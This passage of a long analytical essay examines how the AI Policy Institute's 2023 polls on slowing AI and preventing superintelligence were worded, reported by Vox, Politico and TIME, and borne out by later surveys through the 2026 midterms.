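Almost nobody was undecided on the questions about caution and companies' motives, so AIPI probably offered no "don't know" option. This makes the 71% look stronger than it was. The 63% on superintelligence was the more lopsided result, since about 80% of the people who gave an opinion took AIPI's side. The caution question also combined two claims, that AI's risks exceed its benefits and that society should err on the side of caution, and AIPI put the first in its headline. When YouGov asked in late August about AI's effects on society, 40% expected them to be negative, 15% positive and 29% equally positive and negative,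 according to AI Impacts.

AIPI correctly reported a "2:1 margin" against open-source AI, which lets anyone download and run a model, but the 47% opposed were not a majority, and respondents had read brief arguments before answering. AIPI may also have overstated public interest in distant threats. Voters preferred to focus on "powerful unknown threats" by more than two to one, but AI Impacts found that the risks most on people's minds were familiar ones: misinformation and deepfakes, job losses, and surveillance or hacking.

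The result on companies' motives fits Samuel's argument least well. In Samuel's August article, West treated OpenAI's calls for regulation as a tactic, and Samuel presented the public as sharing that distrust. A month later, 68% of voters said that companies asking for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public. People can distrust executives in general and still trust the motives of those who ask for rules, but a public that does so is more trusting than the one the Vox articles described.

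Samuel seems not to have quoted Daniel Colson in either article, as the copies and extracts contain nothing from him. His comments on the September survey come from the releases. In the first, he said it was "crystal clear that the American public favors leaning toward caution", a bold summary for a release that led with a 47% result. In the second, the AI Policy Institute quoted him as saying that voters were worried about AI's advancement "but not about the U.S falling behind China". That comment fits the answers Samuel reported about "us" and "them". It fits less well with the 73% who wanted to cut Chinese companies off from American cloud computing, although some of them may only have wanted to keep powerful AI out of dangerous hands.

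### Opinion journalism and AIPI's authority

In both articles, Samuel is openly sympathetic to AIPI's conclusions. The first headline sets "normal Americans" against AI companies, and the experts she interviewed, West and Schwarz, both supported her case. She took Altman's and Smith's views from remarks they had made elsewhere. The contrast between the public and the companies is not clear-cut, since Clark, who drew attention to the gap between elite and popular opinion, co-founded one of those companies.

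None of this is improper in opinionated journalism. Samuel told readers at the start of the first article that she had already argued for slowing AI, so they could judge her use of the poll. She named YouGov, gave the sample size, pointed out what she saw as a weakness in the sample, and presented the main opposing argument. Every comparable poll from that year supports her broad claim in August that far more Americans wanted to slow AI down than speed it up. She could also reasonably ask who had authorized the companies to build AGI, whatever a survey found.

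Samuel seems not to have mentioned that AIPI campaigned for slower AI development. Vocal calls it a research organization, probably a rewording of "think tank", and the copy of the September article doesn't describe it at all. Neither mentions the campaigning. A careless rewriter could have dropped a phrase, but if the originals also left it out, readers who knew Samuel's views wouldn't have known the pollster's. They could discount her opinions while taking the 63% as a neutral measurement. Axios had described AIPI's position in half a sentence, and TIME did so for a later poll, writing that AIPI "advocates for 'a more cautious path'". PC Gamer quoted AIPI's support for regulation and said it wasn't suggesting that this had influenced the results.

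The omission mattered more in September than in August. Many other polls supported the general finding on pace, but the claim about superintelligence rested on one question from an advocacy group, and Vox was the first to report it. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), a paper arguing against developing superhuman general-purpose AI, later cited Samuel's September article.

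## Politico's coverage and the later use of the polls

Politico mentioned the superintelligence result in half a sentence, six days after Vox published it. *AI vs. public opinion* (Schreckinger, 2023) appeared in the newsletter Digital Future Daily on September 25, 2023. Schreckinger reviewed eight polls from the previous month and concluded that Americans' views of AI were "dim and getting dimmer". Gallup had found that nearly 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, while 10% thought the opposite. In a Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. A poll by Harris and the nonprofit Mitre found that 39% considered AI "safe and secure", down from 48% the previous November.

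Schreckinger mentioned AIPI in a single paragraph near the end of the article, writing that the think tank had been founded "to push the government to check the grandest ambitions of AI companies". Few other reporters that year stated its goal as plainly.

His roundup also let readers compare AIPI's figures with another poll's, although he didn't compare them himself. He mentioned AIPI's August finding that 56% supported having a federal agency regulate AI. One paragraph earlier, he had reported an Axios and Morning Consult poll in which only a quarter of Americans wanted a new federal agency to do the job and 14% preferred to leave it to the private sector. The remaining 61% or so must have chosen another answer or none. AIPI's 56% probably includes many people who wanted somebody in government to regulate AI but had no strong view on who.

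### The November exclusive

Two months later, on November 29, Robertson devoted the top item of the same newsletter to a new AIPI poll and interviewed Colson about it. Google, which had a lot to lose from a slowdown in AI development, sponsored that day's edition, but this doesn't seem to have softened the coverage.

Robertson gave some of the results as net support and others as plain percentages.

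| Proposal, November 20–21, 2023 | Net support | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent AI impersonations of people without their consent | 60 points | |
| Prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities | 56 points | |
| Treat AI as an incredibly powerful and dangerous technology | 50 points | |
| Slow down the increase in AI capability | 43 points | |
| Require AI companies to monitor use for racist content | 39 points | |
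| Ban political ads that use AI images or voices of real people | 15 points | |
| Ban AI in drone warfare and the nuclear chain of command, by agreement | | 59% |
| Regulate AI in war through an international agreement | | 58% |
| Create a global watchdog for AI | | 51% |
| Ban "smarter-than-human" AI by international treaty | | 41% |

Net support of 56 points is the share in favor minus the share opposed, so the share in favor could be well above 56%. Robertson reported that 15 to 20% of people chose "don't know" on almost every question that allowed it. If 18% did so here, the other 82% split 69 to 13. If the question had no "don't know" option, the split was 78 to 22. The 78 to 22 split looks more likely, because TIME later reported that in AIPI's earlier polling, 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted policy to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities.

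The two figures are of different kinds, so a reader who compared the 56 with the 41 for the treaty would have thought the proposals closer in popularity than they were. With 15 to 20% undecided, as many as 44% could have opposed the treaty, which would put its net support near zero. (Opposition was lower if people could also answer that they were neutral.) Either way, the treaty had no majority. Respondents liked the goal of holding off superhuman AI much more than the one measure in the newsletter that would have banned it outright. The word "quickly" may explain part of the gap, since someone who wants superhuman AI to arrive slowly could support the goal and oppose the treaty. In the July survey, too, far more people favored going slowly than favored a legal pause.

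Robertson called the 15-point net support for banning AI in political ads "relatively wan" and suggested that a partisan difference might explain it. Net support was 29 points among Democrats and 11 among Republicans. But even the Democrats' figure was about half the impersonation proposal's net support among all voters, so party can't be the main reason. A better explanation is that people wanted labels rather than bans. In September, AIPI had asked whether political ads should disclose their use of AI, and net support was 67 points.

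He put the results on superhuman AI under a heading saying that Americans were worried about "x-risk", short for existential risk. But the questions he listed there were about policy goals, and a person might want to prevent superhuman AI because of jobs, or because it sounds unpleasant. Another heading said that the more Americans learned about AI, the more worried they were. A single survey can't show that. Colson supported the claim by citing several years of Pew polling in which awareness and skepticism had both increased. But alarming news about AI also increased over those years, and AI itself got much better, which could also explain the growing skepticism.

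### Colson's account of the public

Colson told Robertson that the public was "very on board with direct restrictions on technology today, and a direct slowdown". He said elected officials weren't taking the idea seriously, but that a slowdown would be "increasingly seriously on the table" as the issue became more politically salient. He also said that almost no elected official would call preventing superhuman AI a priority, and that "there's a big difference between where they are and where the public is".

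This is more useful than Colson's statements in AIPI's press releases, which repeatedly described the public's opinion as clear. In August he called the data "clear", and in September he said it was "crystal clear" that Americans favored caution. After OpenAI fired and rehired Sam Altman, he said it was "abundantly clear" to the public that AI companies could not be left to govern the technology themselves. AIPI's poll from November 29 and 30 gave this claim reasonable support. In it, 59% thought the chaos at OpenAI increased the need for government regulation, and 13% thought it reduced the need. The same poll found that 74% opposed letting automated drones decide whether to kill people, while 10% were in favor.

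In December, Colson again used the phrase "abundantly clear", this time to say that Americans weren't convinced by what tech companies were selling. He wanted policymakers to put up "yield and stop signs". The AI Policy Institute reported that voters backed the European Union's AI Act by nearly four to one, but that ratio left out the 39% who took neither side. The poll found 48% in favor and 13% against, after respondents had read about the law's testing requirements. Support for similar rules in the United States was higher, at 64%.

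On December 6, a week after the newsletter, Colson was the guest on the podcast POLITICO Tech. The notes for the 21-minute episode, Politico's *What the public really thinks about AI* (2023), say that AIPI has set out to measure public attitudes through polls. According to the notes, Colson told the host, Steven Overly, about a bipartisan fear of AI's destructive potential and argued that this fear should spur regulators to act.

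In about ten weeks, AIPI went from one of eight pollsters in Politico's coverage to the subject of a whole podcast episode. The later coverage left out Schreckinger's description of the institute's purpose. Robertson wrote only that AIPI had "conducted regular polling", and the podcast notes present it as an organization that measures opinion. In both, Colson argued for regulation under his own name, so an attentive reader or listener could have worked out his position. But readers of the November newsletter would not have learned from it that the institute had been set up to argue for the same thing.

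Two months later, in February 2024, listeners to the same Politico podcast heard a different view from the survey researcher Lee Rainie, who discussed a comparison of experts' and the public's views of AI. According to Politico's *What really worries people about AI* (2024), the top concern of both groups was the loss of privacy. Rainie warned that the public "isn't yet quite tuned in" to everything elites were thinking about, and that policymakers who ignored the difference risked a backlash. Colson had described elites as lagging behind the public, but Rainie saw a risk that they would get ahead of it. They could both have been right, because most people will support limits on superhuman AI when a pollster brings it up, though few of them were thinking about it beforehand.

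### Concern since 2023

Colson gave Robertson two forecasts that can be checked against later polls. The first was that the public would become "more and more concerned, and more and more skeptical".

Answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement over AI changed little between 2023 and June 2025. The share of people who were more concerned than excited went from 52% to 50%, and the share who were more excited was still 10%. The 2025 figures appear in *What the public really thinks about AI*, an article by Eric Levitz that Vox published in December 2025. Colson's podcast episode has the same title.

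Other questions show a large increase, much of which may be recent. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. It also reports an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026 in which over 70% thought AI was advancing too quickly. As a rough baseline, *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, in which 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it too slow. The two surveys had different designs, but that seems unlikely to explain all of a difference of about 20 points.

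The party more worried about AI has also changed. When Public First asked about the pace of AI in March 2023, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want it slower. In the May 2026 poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. Colson's claim that concern was bipartisan still holds.

Levitz argued that pundits who thought Americans hated AI were misreading the polls. In one survey by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research, 40% were optimistic about AI and 36% pessimistic. In another, by the left-leaning pollster Navigator, 49% had a favorable view of it and 41% an unfavorable one. Gallup found that voters preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security to developing AI as fast as possible, by 80% to 9%, but also that 79% of Americans thought it important for their country to have the most advanced AI. His evidence predates the 2026 polls, and the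 mood has probably soured since. Still, it shows why Colson's two adjectives should not be read as "opposed", since many people who worry about AI also want the United States to be the best at it.

His first forecast was right about the direction but less accurate about the mechanism. He expected concern to grow with awareness, but hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots between 2023 and 2025 and the Pew figure hardly changed.

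### Salience since 2023

The second forecast was that AI would become a more important political issue and that a slowdown would then get serious attention. But three weeks before Robertson's newsletter, Tech Newsday's *AI regulation ranks low among Americans’ priorities* (2023) reported an Axios and Morning Consult survey in which regulating AI ranked eleventh of 15 priorities. The survey complements AIPI's November poll, which tested support for AI policies without comparing them with inflation or health care.

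Later surveys give very different answers depending on how they ask.

| Date | Pollster | What people did | Share for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gallup | Named the most important issue | Under 1% | |
| November 2023 | Axios and Morning Consult | Rated 15 priorities | 27% called regulating AI a top priority | Eleventh of 15 |
| December 2025 | AP-NORC | Named up to five problems for the government | 3%, including technology and social media | Immigration, 44% |
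| December 2025 | Navigator | Chose their top five issues | 7% | |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| October 2026 | Gallup | Rated issues in their vote for Congress | 30% called data center construction extremely important | Iran, 47% |

Levitz used the 3% figure to argue that AI was not yet a top concern. AP-NORC (2025) let people list up to five problems in their own words, and AI did not make the top ten, in which taxes came last with 13%. The 3% may not be a real increase from Gallup's figure of under 1% in 2023, because AP-NORC gave people five chances to mention AI instead of one and used a wider category.

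The jump from 3% to 35% within a year is mostly due to how the question was asked. People are more likely to agree that AI matters when a survey names it than to think of it themselves when listing the country's problems. The fairest comparison is between 27% in November 2023 and 35% in October 2026, because both surveys named AI. That suggests a modest rise, although one question was about regulating AI and the other about AI as a voting issue.

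The economy still dominated the 2026 midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), which reports both October surveys, puts AI well behind living costs, health care and the war with Iran. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, likewise found the economy, health care and the war at the top of Gallup's list. Senior congressional staffers had expected this. In a spring survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of them thought inflation and the cost of living would be among voters' three most important issues, while 6% thought AI or data centers would. The staffers had the order about right, though Colson might take the 6% as proof that Washington was still out of touch.

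Candidates did begin to campaign on AI, or at least on data centers. The Republican nominee for governor of Wisconsin ran ads attacking his opponent as "data center David Crowley", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won a Republican House primary after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban. Abdul El-Sayed, who won the Democratic Senate primary in Michigan, had called for state and federal moratoriums on new data centers.

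They had reason to think it would help. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centers in their area, and only 8% liked them. Even among Republican voters, more than three times as many disliked such officials as liked them. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the public was evenly split on data centers in September 2025. By the following September, 72% opposed an AI data center in their community, according to the Quinnipiac poll that EconoTimes cites.

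Colson was right that politicians would eventually take up restrictions on AI, and a moratorium on data centers is about as direct a slowdown as a legislature could order. But AIPI had set out to concentrate on catastrophe and extinction, and in November 2023 Colson was talking about superhuman capabilities, whereas much of the anger at data centers is about electricity bills and the environment. A candidate can oppose a data center in Wyoming without having any opinion on superintelligence or objecting to its development elsewhere. Either party could also still win over the public on broader AI policy. In July 2026, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on it.

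### Recognition and influence

The early polls made the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) a regular source. In January 2024 it ran another survey and released it under a headline saying that voters preferred candidates who wanted to regulate AI. The next month, Seven Letter (2024), a communications firm, used the survey in a slide presentation on AI polling, alongside one by Ipsos. According to the slide, 77% of voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI and 23% wanted it to do less. These figures add up to 100%, so they include no separate category for people who were happy with the current amount of regulation. The write-up of the AIMS survey reported AIPI's 72% alongside its own results and also included the less lopsided version of the question.

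AIPI got another exclusive in early July 2024, when TIME published *U.S. Voters Value Safe AI Development Over Racing Against China*, based on a survey of 1,040 Americans from late June. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. AIPI had described the careful approach as one that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal that is hard to oppose.

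Colson's summary had become milder by then. He told TIME that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option", that people also thought it risky to give industry free rein, and that they overwhelmingly chose a third way when AIPI offered one. This is consistent with what he had told Politico about a slowdown, since slowing development doesn't mean stopping it. It also fits the Public First poll of March 2023, in which the middle answer was the most popular.

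At the end of the article, TIME reused AIPI's first survey, reporting that 83% of Americans believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and that 82% wanted to slow AI down "to account for that risk", while 8% wanted to speed it up. TIME didn't date the survey, although the interviews were almost a year old. The two results came from separate questions, but TIME's wording implied that the public wanted a slowdown because it feared a catastrophe. Some respondents surely reasoned that way, but AIPI hadn't asked for their reasons.

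Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, was still citing the August 2023 results in a memo in April 2026. In November 2026, the AI Policy Institute's homepage still displayed four of them without a date. Newer polls would often serve the institute's purpose better, so it may be that nobody has updated the page. To a visitor, the undated results look like current opinion, though they were collected before most Americans had used a chatbot.

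All of this is evidence that reporters, consultants and other advocates treated AIPI as a source of numbers about AI. Evidence that the polls influenced policy would be, for example, a legislator who changed a vote or a bill and gave the polls as a reason. The 2023 surveys are unlikely to have shaped Biden's executive order or the EU's AI Act, because AIPI asked about the order at about the time Biden signed it and about the Act only after European negotiators had agreed on its terms. The data center campaigns of 2026 look more like a response to local anger than to national polling on AI risk.

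Colson told TIME in 2024 that Congress was "so slow to act" that there was a lot of interest in leaving AI rules to government agencies, which the Supreme Court had just made harder.
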